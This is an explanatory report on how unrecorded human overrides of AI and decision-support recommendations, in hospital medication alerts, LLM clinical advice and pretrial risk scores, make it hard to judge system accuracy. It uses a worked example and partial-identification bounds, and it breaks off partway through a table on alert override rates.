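# Undisclosed human overrides and the evaluation of AI recommendations

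## Recommendations, overrides and decision records

Many AI systems advise people and leave the decision to them. Hospital software may warn a doctor that a patient is at risk of cardiac arrest, and a scoring tool may estimate for a judge how likely an arrestee is to miss a court date. A recommendation is the action, score or forecast that the system offers. The final action is what the person then does, and it is an override if it departs from the recommendation. Overrides make these systems harder to evaluate because a good result may come from the recommendation, from the person's departure from it, or from unrelated circumstances. An evaluator needs at least a record of the recommendation and the final action to tell these apart, and often nobody has kept that record.

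In 2023 Inha University Hospital in South Korea ran a year-long trial of DeepCARS, software that estimates a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest from four routine vital signs. Staff could choose whether to review a patient's treatment after an alert. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software raised alerts in 2,906 admissions, and that staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of them (48.4%). Cardiac arrests on the ward occurred in 1.06% of those admissions, compared with 2.07% of the admissions in which staff did neither. Some of the paper's authors work for VUNO, which makes the software. The paper recommends building the alerts into routine care.

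The software had flagged every patient in both groups, so those two percentages compare patients whose alerts staff responded to with patients whose alerts got no response, not care with and without the software. Staff responded more often when a patient's conventional warning scores were also worse at the time of the alert, so some of these patients would probably have received attention anyway. Many of the patients who got no response had come in while the hospital's rapid response team, which works on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., was off duty. The no-response group also combines cases where a doctor read the alert and judged the patient stable with cases where the doctor never looked at it. Park and colleagues adjusted for age, department and weekday of admission, among other things, but not for the hour or for the warning score at the time of the alert. The lower arrest rate could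 reflect a good warning system, staff who knew which warnings mattered, or daytime staffing.

### From recommendation to outcome

The path from recommendation to outcome is easy to follow in AI Consult, a tool that the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health built into its electronic medical record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When a clinician fills in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the record system sends the notes to a large language model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The last steps are the clinician's choice of treatment and the patient's outcome.

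*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses A for the recommendation, Z for whether the person sees it (1 if so, 0 if not), D(Z) for the final action and Y(D) for the outcome. Writing the outcome as Y(D) assumes that showing the recommendation can change the outcome only by changing the final action. This assumption would fail if, say, a judge told an arrestee his risk score and the arrestee behaved differently because of it.

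A decision record is the stored data on one such decision, and each step can add to the record or leave a gap. The recommendation is the easiest part to keep because software can store it automatically. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that this is possible even when nobody sees the recommendation. Whether the person read it is harder to establish. A click on a red pop-up proves that the alert was on the screen, but not that the clinician agreed with it, and a yellow bell may go unopened.

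There is usually no record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians called up with a button. Physicians on a review panel compared the notes from before and after the advice in 1,469 visits. In 917 of them (62%), the advice had led to no change. Where the notes did change, the comparison could not establish that the advice was the reason, because the clinician might already have had the same idea and not yet typed it.

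Records of decisions that involve several people have further gaps. At two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sent alerts to nurses, who chose their answers from a list. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses closed only about 5.9% of alerts without an answer, and that more than half of the answers were that the nurse would notify a physician immediately. This record is better than most, but it contains the nurse's intention rather than the physician's decision about treatment.

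The outcome also depends on what researchers choose to measure. Korom and colleagues had independent physicians rate the documentation of visits, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of an almost identical tool in the same network. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, which was not a significant difference.

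### Rejecting, changing and ignoring

Clinicians in that trial were free to accept, modify or disregard the advice. A panel of family physicians later reviewed 1,000 visits with red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people overrode, is therefore about 80% if partial adherence counts as an override and 23% if it does not. This report counts any departure from a recommendation as an override, and a departure can take three forms.

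A person rejects a recommendation when they consider it and do something else. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* provides a full record of rejection, with each clinician's first diagnosis, the system's diagnosis and the clinician's final diagnosis. The first diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians switched to the system's answer in 395 of these and rejected it in 104, keeping their own answer 90 times and choosing a third one 14 times. In another 33 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis was correct and matched the system's, but the clinician then changed to a wrong one. These are also overrides, and a count limited to initial disagreements would miss them.

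Changing a recommendation means keeping only part of it, as when a doctor orders the suggested drug at a lower dose or edits a draft before signing it. Ignoring one means acting without weighing it, perhaps without having opened it. An ignored recommendation is overridden only if the final action differs from it. If a clinician never opens the yellow bell but happens to order the test it suggested, the recommendation counts as accepted in the data, because acceptance means only that the final action matches.

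An override is undisclosed when the people who evaluate the system cannot see it, because nobody recorded it or because the record never reached them. The term does not imply concealment. A doctor may have nowhere to enter an override reason (the explanation for departing from the advice), and a hospital may store overrides without sending them to the software's developer. Overrides stored this way are undisclosed to the developer even though the hospital can see them.

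A study at Qilu Hospital in China is a plain example. A language model drafted discharge instructions for 101 patients with diabetic kidney disease, and junior doctors revised the drafts and finalized them. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, had four specialists score the finished documents against instructions that other junior doctors had written alone. The assisted version scored at least one point higher on a five-point scale in 100 of the 101 cases. But the study did not systematically record how much the doctors edited. The drafts may have been excellent as they stood, or the doctors may have repaired them, and the scores fit either account. (The specialists could also tell which documents were which, so the size of the gain is uncertain in any case.)

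### Three settings

Medication alerts are the oldest large source of evidence on overrides. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks the order and interrupts the doctor with a warning if it finds a problem, such as a recorded allergy. Many of these warnings are false alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates can exceed 90%.

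Pretrial risk scores go to judges deciding whether to release an arrestee before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment calculates scores from the arrestee's age and criminal history, and a formula turns them into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of cases where the judge did not, so most of the agreement did not depend on the judge seeing the recommendation.

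The third setting is sales forecasting, where planning software predicts how much of each product a company will sell. A planner then raises or lowers the figure, for instance because of a promotion that the software has no data on. If the company kept the software's original forecast, it can later compare both figures with actual sales.

### Three kinds of performance

Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish AI-alone performance (how good decisions would be if the system made them by itself), human-alone performance (how good they would be if people made them without the system) and human-with-AI performance (how good they are when people decide after seeing the recommendation). The success rate of a system in use measures only human-with-AI performance, so a weak system with careful users can have the same rate as a strong system with careless ones.

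The accuracy of a recommendation followed automatically, a person deciding alone and a person who sees the recommendation can differ a good deal. In Dane County, showing the recommendation to the judge did not change the rate of wrong decisions. Following the formula automatically would have predicted both missed court dates and new violent crime less accurately than the judge did, with or without the recommendation, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who posed no such risk. The assisted judge's decisions alone would not have revealed that weakness.

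Research on sepsis treatment found a similar split. In past patient records, following the system's recommendations was associated with better outcomes than what doctors had done. But when *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested the system on written descriptions of complex cases, it tended to do worse than clinicians, and seeing its advice did not significantly change the quality of their decisions. Another sepsis system, the AI Clinician, became known for the finding that, in past records, fewer patients died when their doctors' doses matched its suggestions. *Precision medicine in sepsis* cautions that this does not show that following the system would improve outcomes. Doctors and software may agree more often on patients who are easier to treat.

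Accuracy on test data also does not measure what happens once people use a system. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that evaluations should measure the effect on decisions and their consequences, which depends on how readily people respond to the advice. People's own performance can also change as they use a system. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits that initially drew a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they had learned what would trigger one. "Human-alone" can therefore mean people who have never used the system or people who have just lost access to it. Wang and Baiocchi treat the difference between the two as a separate effect to estimate.

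### Causes and responsibility

Causal attribution concerns what produced an outcome, which depends on what would have happened if the person had acted differently or had never seen the recommendation. Moral and legal responsibility concern who had a duty to get the decision right. The cause of an error and the party responsible for it can differ. In the study of the earlier AI Consult, the reviewers judged 115 of the 1,469 responses potentially harmful and found that the clinician's final notes reflected the harmful advice in 67 cases. Agweyu and colleagues also note that clinicians kept full authority over their decisions, so a licensing board might hold the clinician responsible in all 67 cases, even though the advice could have caused the error.

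Oversight rules can widen this gap. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that requiring a human overseer lets vendors and agencies shift accountability for a faulty algorithm onto the front-line worker who uses it. An evaluator who assumed that the person blamed had caused the failure would conclude that the algorithm had worked.

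### Who needs the answer

Undisclosed overrides can mislead developers about what to fix. If doctors are quietly correcting a model's mistakes, a developer who sees only good outcomes will leave the mistakes in and may sell the next version for use without a doctor. If doctors are overriding sound advice, the developer may retrain a model that was not at fault.

Hospitals and other deployers often have to decide whether to enforce the advice. At Inha, patients whose staff responded to more than 90% of alerts had two to four times fewer bad outcomes than patients whose staff responded to fewer than half. This would be a reason to make responses mandatory if the unanswered alerts were missed chances to help patients. But if staff were sensibly ignoring false alarms, mandatory responses would pull them away from sicker patients.

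Regulators often allow a risky system on condition that a person supervises it. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the supervision these policies expect, and proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Without separate performance figures for the system and for the people using it, a regulator may approve a poor system because someone oversees it, even if that person does not improve the decisions.

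People affected by a decision need to know whether it followed the recommendation or overrode it, so that they can contest the right one. In Dane County, the judge saw a recommendation of a signature bond in 613 cases and imposed cash bail in 70 of them. An arrestee in one of those 70 cases who blamed the formula for the bail would be challenging a recommendation for release rather than the judge's override of it.

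## Why one success rate fits several explanations

Suppose a system advises reviewers on 1,000 cases. Each case has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Exactly one of them is right, and the outcome is good if the reviewer takes the right action. The log contains a recommendation and an outcome for every case but has no field for the final action, because its designers assumed that reviewers would follow every recommendation. In the log, 900 of the outcomes are good.

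It would be natural to conclude that the system is right 90% of the time, but the same log could come from any of these worlds:

- **World A:** The system is right 900 times and nobody overrides it.
- **World B:** The system is right 800 times. Reviewers correct 120 of its 200 errors and spoil 20 of its right answers, so there are 800 + 120 − 20 = 900 good outcomes.
- **World C:** The system is right 960 times. Reviewers correct none of its 40 errors and spoil 60 right answers, so there are 960 − 60 = 900 good outcomes.

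The logs from worlds A and B can match line by line as well as in total. For example, both logs could contain a line showing a recommendation of action 1 and a good outcome. In world A, action 1 was right and the reviewer took it. In world B, action 0 may have been right and the reviewer may have switched to it.

Changing the arrangement would affect each world differently. If the organisation dismissed its reviewers and let the system decide, bad outcomes would stay at 100 in world A, double to 200 in world B and fall to 40 in world C.

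### Corrections and harm

Let S be the observed success rate and a the system's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which its recommendation is right. Let c be the share of cases in which an override replaces a wrong action with the right one, and h the share in which an override replaces the right action with a wrong one. A case can end well in two ways. Either the system was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, which happens in a − h of cases, or the system was wrong and the reviewer corrected it, which happens in c of them. Adding the two gives

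S = a + c − h

In world B, the system's accuracy is 0.80, reviewers' corrections add 0.12, and the right answers they spoiled subtract 0.02, which gives a success rate of 0.90. The log records only the success rate, S, so the system's accuracy, a, could be anything from 0 to 1. Over 1,000 answers, S would also be 0.90 if the system was always wrong and reviewers corrected 900 answers, or if it was always right and they spoiled 100.

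McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, derive a more general version of this equation. They start with the loss from following every recommendation, then add the loss people cause by departing from the recommendations and subtract the loss they avoid. Errors can carry different weights, so hiring a bad applicant can count for more than turning away a good one. They also note that companies often build a system to recommend whatever looks best on its own data. This implicitly assumes that people will follow the advice, which amounts to setting c and h to zero, as in world A.

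The evidence is too mixed for an evaluator to narrow the possibilities by assuming that people correct more than they spoil. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a growing number of studies in which people with algorithmic advice often decided worse than the algorithm would have alone, which means that h was larger than c. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while a randomly chosen AI system was right only a little over half the time. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes a similar disagreement among studies of whether assistance makes people more accurate than they are alone. It attributes the mixed results to how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and how the person combines the two.

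The equation also treats each case as separate. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) proves that, in a sequence of decisions, even rare departures from an algorithm's advice can make results arbitrarily worse than the algorithm's expected performance. An override early in a patient's treatment can change the situation that all later recommendations must address, so a count of spoiled answers may understate the harm.

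### What the override rate adds

Now suppose the organisation also knows how many recommendations reviewers overrode, but not which ones. With two actions every override either corrects or spoils, so the override rate is v = c + h. Replacing c with v − h in the first equation gives

a = S − v + 2h

The 2 appears because moving one override from the corrective to the harmful column lowers c by one and raises h by one. The system must then have been right in two more cases to produce the same S.

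The harmful share h cannot be below 0 or above v. It also cannot exceed 1 − S, because every harmful override ends in a bad outcome. So h lies between 0 and the smaller of v and 1 − S. (If v is larger than S, as it could be for drug alerts that doctors nearly always override, h must also be at least v − S, since there are not enough good outcomes for all the overrides to have been corrective.)

With S = 0.90 and v = 0.14, h can range from 0 to 0.10, and the system's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.96. At an accuracy of 0.76, the system made 240 errors, and reviewers corrected 140 of them without spoiling any right answers. At 0.96, it made 40 errors, and reviewers corrected all of them but spoiled 100 right answers. World B lies between the two. The override rate rules out worlds A and C, where reviewers overrode 0% and 6% of recommendations, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers helped.

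A higher override rate can settle that question. If reviewers had overridden 25% of recommendations and 90% of outcomes were still good, at most 10 points of the 25 could have been harmful, and at least 15 must have been corrective. The system's accuracy would then be between 0.65 and 0.85, below the success rate of 0.90. In general, overrides must have helped on balance if the override rate v is more than twice the failure rate 1 − S.

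Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. The range for a is an identification problem. With 1,000 cases, the 95% margin of sampling error on S is about ±2 percentage points. With a million cases, the margin would be about ±0.06 points, but the range for a would still be 20 points wide. Narrowing that range calls for better data, such as a record of which recommendations the reviewers overrode.

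The limits on h come from working out how often two things can happen together (here an override and a bad outcome) when only the frequency of each is known. Manski traces the general answer to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1951, and the idea to the logician George Boole about a century earlier. Economists now call this kind of analysis partial identification. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the values that could all have produced the same data as "observationally equivalent", and calls the complete set of them the sharp identification region. In the example, that region contains 101 values, from 0.760 to 0.960 in steps of 0.002, one for each possible number of harmful overrides.

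Manski recommends reporting the whole range and taking it into account when making decisions. Many evaluators would rather report one number, and world A is attractive because it is the simplest explanation, but Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Under his approach, an organisation thinking of dismissing its reviewers would have to consider that bad outcomes might rise from 100 to 240 or fall to 40.

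### The outcome of the action not taken

In potential-outcome notation, each case has two potential outcomes before anyone acts. Y(0) is what would happen under action 0, and Y(1) is what would happen under action 1. An outcome of 1 is good and an outcome of 0 is bad, the reverse of Ben-Michael and colleagues' coding. As before, D is the final action and A is the recommendation, so the observed outcome is Y(D). The other outcome is the counterfactual, which is never observed. The statistician Paul Holland called this difficulty "the fundamental problem of causal inference", as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) recall in *Challenges in Statistics*.

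Y(A) is the outcome that would have followed if the system had decided. The success rate S is the average of the observed outcome, Y(D), over all cases, and the system's accuracy a is the average of Y(A). When the reviewer accepts the recommendation, A and D are the same action, so the observed outcome is both Y(D) and Y(A), but when the reviewer overrides it, Y(A) is not observed.

The example fills this gap by assuming that exactly one action is right, or Y(0) + Y(1) = 1, so the outcome of the action taken reveals which one it was. An overridden recommendation was right if and only if the override turned out badly. An evaluator who has the recommendation, the final action and the outcome for each case can therefore sort the cases into four groups and calculate the system's accuracy exactly.

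| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, good outcome | 900 | 780 | 900 |
| Accepted, bad outcome | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Overridden, good outcome | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Overridden, bad outcome | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| System right (accepted and good, plus overridden and bad) | 900 | 800 | 960 |

The original log contains 900 good and 100 bad outcomes in all three worlds because it merges accepted and overridden cases. Adding one field, the final action, separates the two kinds of cases without an experiment or statistical model.

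The estimate of the system's accuracy depends heavily on the assumption, though. A patient might recover on either of two drugs, or on neither, and if an arrestee is held in jail, no one can observe whether he would have come to court. If the outcome gave no information about the action not taken, the recommendations in world B's 140 overridden cases might all have turned out well or all badly, and the system's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.92. Ben-Michael and colleagues add that whether a decision was correct may depend on both potential outcomes. Their measure uses only what would happen if the judge released the arrestee on a signature bond, because using both would require stronger assumptions.

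A smaller problem arises when there are more than two possible actions, because an override can replace one wrong answer with another, as when a doctor rejects a wrong diagnosis and chooses a different wrong one. This happens often on hard questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected a wrong AI suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. If world B had allowed a third action, its 20 failed overrides might have replaced right answers or wrong ones, so the system's accuracy would be between 0.78 and 0.80.

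Neither difficulty arises if the correct answer can be established independently. The share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, for example, does not depend on what the pathologist or the software estimates, so a careful count can be used to check both estimates.

### Four logs compared

Organisations log different parts of a decision. The table covers cases where every log also contains the outcome, there are two possible actions, and the outcome shows which one was right.

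| The log contains | An evaluator can calculate | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Final action only | Success rate; which action was right in each case | System's accuracy; override rate; corrective and harmful overrides |
| Recommendation only | Success rate; how often the system recommended each action | System's accuracy; override rate; corrective and harmful overrides |
| Recommendation and final action | Success rate; system's accuracy; override rate; corrective and harmful overrides | How well people would decide without the advice |
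| Recommendation, final action and the person's judgement before the advice | All of the above, plus the accuracy of the first judgement | Whether the advice caused a change of mind; how people would decide if they expected no advice |

**Final action only.** By itself this log gives only human-with-AI performance, but rerunning the software can sometimes fill the gap. An evaluator who still has the original inputs can compare each new recommendation with the action that proved right. The same approach works for systems that nobody consulted at the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County cases to evaluate a large language model that had played no part in the trial, and found that replacing the judge with it would have led to worse decisions. (Because the outcomes of some actions were hidden, they had to work with ranges instead of exact figures.)

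A log that records only the recommendation is more likely to mislead because it looks like a test of the system. A dashboard that matches recommendations with outcomes will show 90% accuracy in all three worlds. An answer key would correct that figure, and comparing it with the success rate would give the net effect of the overrides, since c − h = S − a. But it would not separate the corrections from the harm. In world B, the net gain of 100 cases could come from 100 corrections and no harm, or from 200 corrections and 100 right answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones. An organisation that wants to train its reviewers needs to know which happened.

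An evaluator who has both the AI's recommendation and the person's final action can check whether people override the right recommendations, as well as how many they override. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, on questions where the model had low confidence, people adopted 77.0% of the AI's correct suggestions and 61.0% of its incorrect ones, so they were somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad. An override rate alone would not show this difference. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) warns of a related problem with measuring how close people's corrections stay to the AI's proposal, since staying close may reflect trust or compliance without any improvement in the result.

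These records also help in judging a system designed with overrides in mind. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the recommendations that lead to the best final decisions may not be the best ones to follow automatically, because the designer can expect people to override some of them. In such a system, a low a may be acceptable if c is high enough to make up for it.

The two fields don't show how well the reviewers would have done without advice. World B's reviewers might have chosen the same action in every case, in which case they would have been right 900 times alone and the system added nothing. Or they might have got 200 of the 780 correctly accepted cases wrong and been right only 700 times. McLaughlin and Spiess narrow this range a little by assuming that a recommendation can move a person towards the recommended action but never away from it. A reviewer who overrode the advice would then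 have chosen the same action without it. This assumption determines what the reviewers would have done alone in the 140 cases they overrode, 120 right and 20 wrong, but not in the 860 they accepted. Their accuracy without advice could still be anywhere from 12% to 98%.

When people answer before they see the AI's recommendation, their first answer provides the missing baseline. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its comparison of people, AI and the two together on this answer. If the first answer, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis (2026) list all eight in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, 20 of which had people decide before and after seeing the advice. They note that two common measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they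 switch after seeing its advice, do not show whether agreeing or switching was right.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Without a record of the expert's first answer, those cases would have looked the same as ones in which the expert had been wrong from the start.

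Even so, the AI may not have caused all of the 7%. Experts find this task hard and often disagree about it, and some might have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first judgement and the advice already agree, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the AI. A reviewer who knows that advice is coming may also put less effort into the first answer than one who decides alone, so even this log may understate what people could do without the system.

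## How overrides escape the record in hospitals and elsewhere

A log that has fields for both the recommendation and the final action is useful only if its entries are true. People can depart from a recommendation in ways that leave a misleading entry or none. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from medication alerts and other hospital warnings, but some of the most detailed comes from the pretrial officers who prepare risk scores for judges.

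### Dismissing an alert, or following it later

When a doctor closes an alert, the log shows only that the alert appeared and was dismissed. The doctor may have disagreed with the advice, closed the alert without reading it, or agreed but put off acting on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what doctors' clicks meant in a trial at 15 primary care clinics. The alert interrupted doctors when they opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. It suggested a drug order, a blood test and an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. The doctor had to accept it, override it with a reason, or click "remind me next visit".

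Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and deferred another 182 (14.6%). The most common reasons they gave for overriding were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which means many of them had postponed the decision without rejecting the advice. Accepting an alert only placed the suggested orders in a cart, and the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed 32.5% of the blood tests they had put there and none of the consultations.

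Doctors who received the alert took the recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% among doctors whose software ran it silently. The trial assigned doctors at random, so the alert probably caused the difference, although judged by those clicks it had mostly failed. Samal and colleagues infer that some doctors who did not order through the alert placed the order themselves elsewhere in the record system. The log counts their dismissals as overrides, even though their final action matched the recommendation.

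The opposite error occurred in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where medication alerts appear beside the order and need no response. A physician who dropped or changed an order after an alert appeared from the log data to have accepted the advice. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) read the medical records and found that many physicians had placed the same order again within 48 hours.

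Their sample contained 382 alerts, of which the log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as not. The record review found 355 overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. The override rate for the same set of alerts was 52% by the log and 93% by the medical records. (The sample came from 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, so neither figure describes the whole department.)

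Doctors also accept advice by accident. In four cases in the kidney trial, the doctor apparently signed a drug order by mistake, and only a message from the patient revealed it.

### Choosing the quickest reason

Many hospitals ask users for a reason when they override an alert, but the recorded reason is sometimes irrelevant. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected data on 3.1 million drug interaction alerts at ten US sites. Users overrode 91% of them. The sites offered between 3 and 100 standard reasons, and many used one list for every type of alert. In 84,911 overrides, about 4% of those with a reason, the user picked one that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as the patient not being pregnant.

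An evaluator can spot those entries. But when a doctor clicks the first plausible item on the list, the entry looks like a considered explanation. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues suspect that many users do this, though they could not determine from their data how many.

At two Saudi hospitals, physicians overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million medication alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 37.7% of the overrides, the physician chose a menu item stating that no reason had been selected. In another 43.4%, the physician chose "physician approved override", which also gives no reason. Physicians could type an explanation as well, but 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were meaningless characters, such as a single letter or "CCCC".

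Some override reasons state what the doctor will do next, so they can be checked. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They took the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides from each at random, 496 in all. A physician and a pharmacist set aside 158 in which they considered the drug combination inappropriate. For the other 338, a pharmacist read the patients' records to see whether the clinicians had done what they said they would. "Will monitor as recommended" counted as done if the clinician ordered the right test within a set time, such as two weeks for digoxin or 12 weeks for lithium.

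Clinicians had ordered the monitoring in 43 of 121 cases (36%) and adjusted the dose as promised in 21 of 35 (60%). In 63 of the 78 cases (81%) where they said the patient already tolerated the combination, the patient had been on the newer drug long enough to support the claim. The sample consisted of the clinicians who overrode the most, so others may be more reliable. The records sometimes contained better explanations than the log. Clinicians had chosen "other" and left the explanation blank in 80 overrides, and the reviewer found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them.

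The broken promises matter because this reason is so common. At the ten US sites, "will monitor or take precautions" made up 40% of the reasons users gave. At nearly all of those sites, the doctor had to close the alert and then order the monitoring separately, which makes it easy to forget. An evaluator who takes the reason at face value will count an unmonitored patient as one whose doctor managed the risk.

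### Changing the inputs or adding to the output

People can also change what the system recommends. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, 48 of them in Virginia. Officers there enter an arrestee's details into a risk tool, which recommends release or detention. An officer who disagrees can formally override the recommendation by entering a different one and writing a short justification for the court.

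Officers can also disagree with a recommendation less visibly, because some of the inputs are matters of judgement. In one office, an officer counted arrestees as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30. Another officer told Riley about changing the entries for employment and drug history in borderline cases "to see where it falls". This usually made no difference, but in a few cases it changed the recommendation, and the officer sometimes kept the new one.

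The log of such a case contains inputs, the recommendation they produce and a final action that matches it, so it looks like an ordinary acceptance. The recommendation the officer disagreed with is lost unless the software kept every version. Rerunning the software on the stored inputs would only reproduce the altered recommendation.

Officers can also argue against a recommendation without overriding it. Under Virginia's guidelines, they should override no more than 15% of recommendations, and Riley found that one way around this limit was to write an explanation to the court. An officer can describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without entering an override. The log then shows the tool's recommendation unchanged, even though the judge also read an argument against it. If the judge is persuaded, the override appears to have come from the judge alone.

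Edits are even harder to detect when the system's output is text. At Qilu Hospital, for example, the finished discharge instructions did not show whether a doctor had corrected a comma or a dose in the AI's draft.

### Working outside the system

Some decisions never reach the log because the system played no part in them. A "smart" infusion pump checks a nurse's settings against safe limits in a drug library, but only if the nurse selects the drug from that library. If the nurse programs the pump by hand, the log contains no alert and no override. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found no significant correlation between how consistently hospitals used their libraries and their override rates (ρ = −0.14, p = 0.16), so a hospital's override rate gave little indication of how often its nurses bypassed the checks.

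Virginia's risk tool requires an interview with the arrestee in jail. Pretrial officers told Riley they suspected that jail staff sometimes falsely reported that an arrestee had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. Those arrestees received no score, and a judge could take the missing score as a sign that they had refused to cooperate. A comparison of recommendations with final actions would leave them out.

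### How often doctors override medication alerts

To calculate an override rate, researchers have to decide what counts as an override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020), an earlier study of the Seoul emergency department, used a separate rule for each type of alert. An override meant completing the order unchanged after an allergy alert, leaving the dose and duration as they were after a dose alert, and ordering both drugs after an interaction alert. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital instead of using logs. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

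Postponed decisions are another source of disagreement. In the kidney trial, the override rate is 59.6% if they are not counted as overrides and 74.3% if they are.

Definitions like these account for some of the spread in published rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of various medication alerts, with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug interaction alerts, with rates from 55.4% to 95.7% and a pooled estimate of 79.8%.

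Override rates for allergy alerts can be even higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts in 2023, an average of 11 alerts for each patient who had any. Weingart and colleagues had already found an override rate of 91.2% for allergy alerts in data from 2000.

### Whether the overrides were appropriate

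To find out whether doctors were right to override alerts, researchers usually draw up criteria for each type of alert from clinical guidelines. Pharmacists or physicians then apply the criteria to a sample of patients' records. Most of the studies that Poly and colleagues examined used this method, and their reviewers agreed closely. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. It was much lower in Seoul, at 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the physician had responded well.

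An alert can be correct and the override still appropriate. Alsaidan and colleagues judged the two separately in a sample of 307 overridden alerts. They found that 80% of the alerts had followed their own rules, and that about 80% of the overrides were right given the patient's condition. All 40 egg-allergy alerts in the sample had followed their rules, and physicians had been right to override 38 of them. Park, Chae and colleagues used a harder test for alerts, which was whether each one suited the patient and helped the physician. Only 7.3% passed, and 92.4% of the physicians' responses were appropriate.

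Results also vary by the type of alert. The table gives the lowest and highest figures that Poly and colleagues found for each.

| Alert about | Override rate | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
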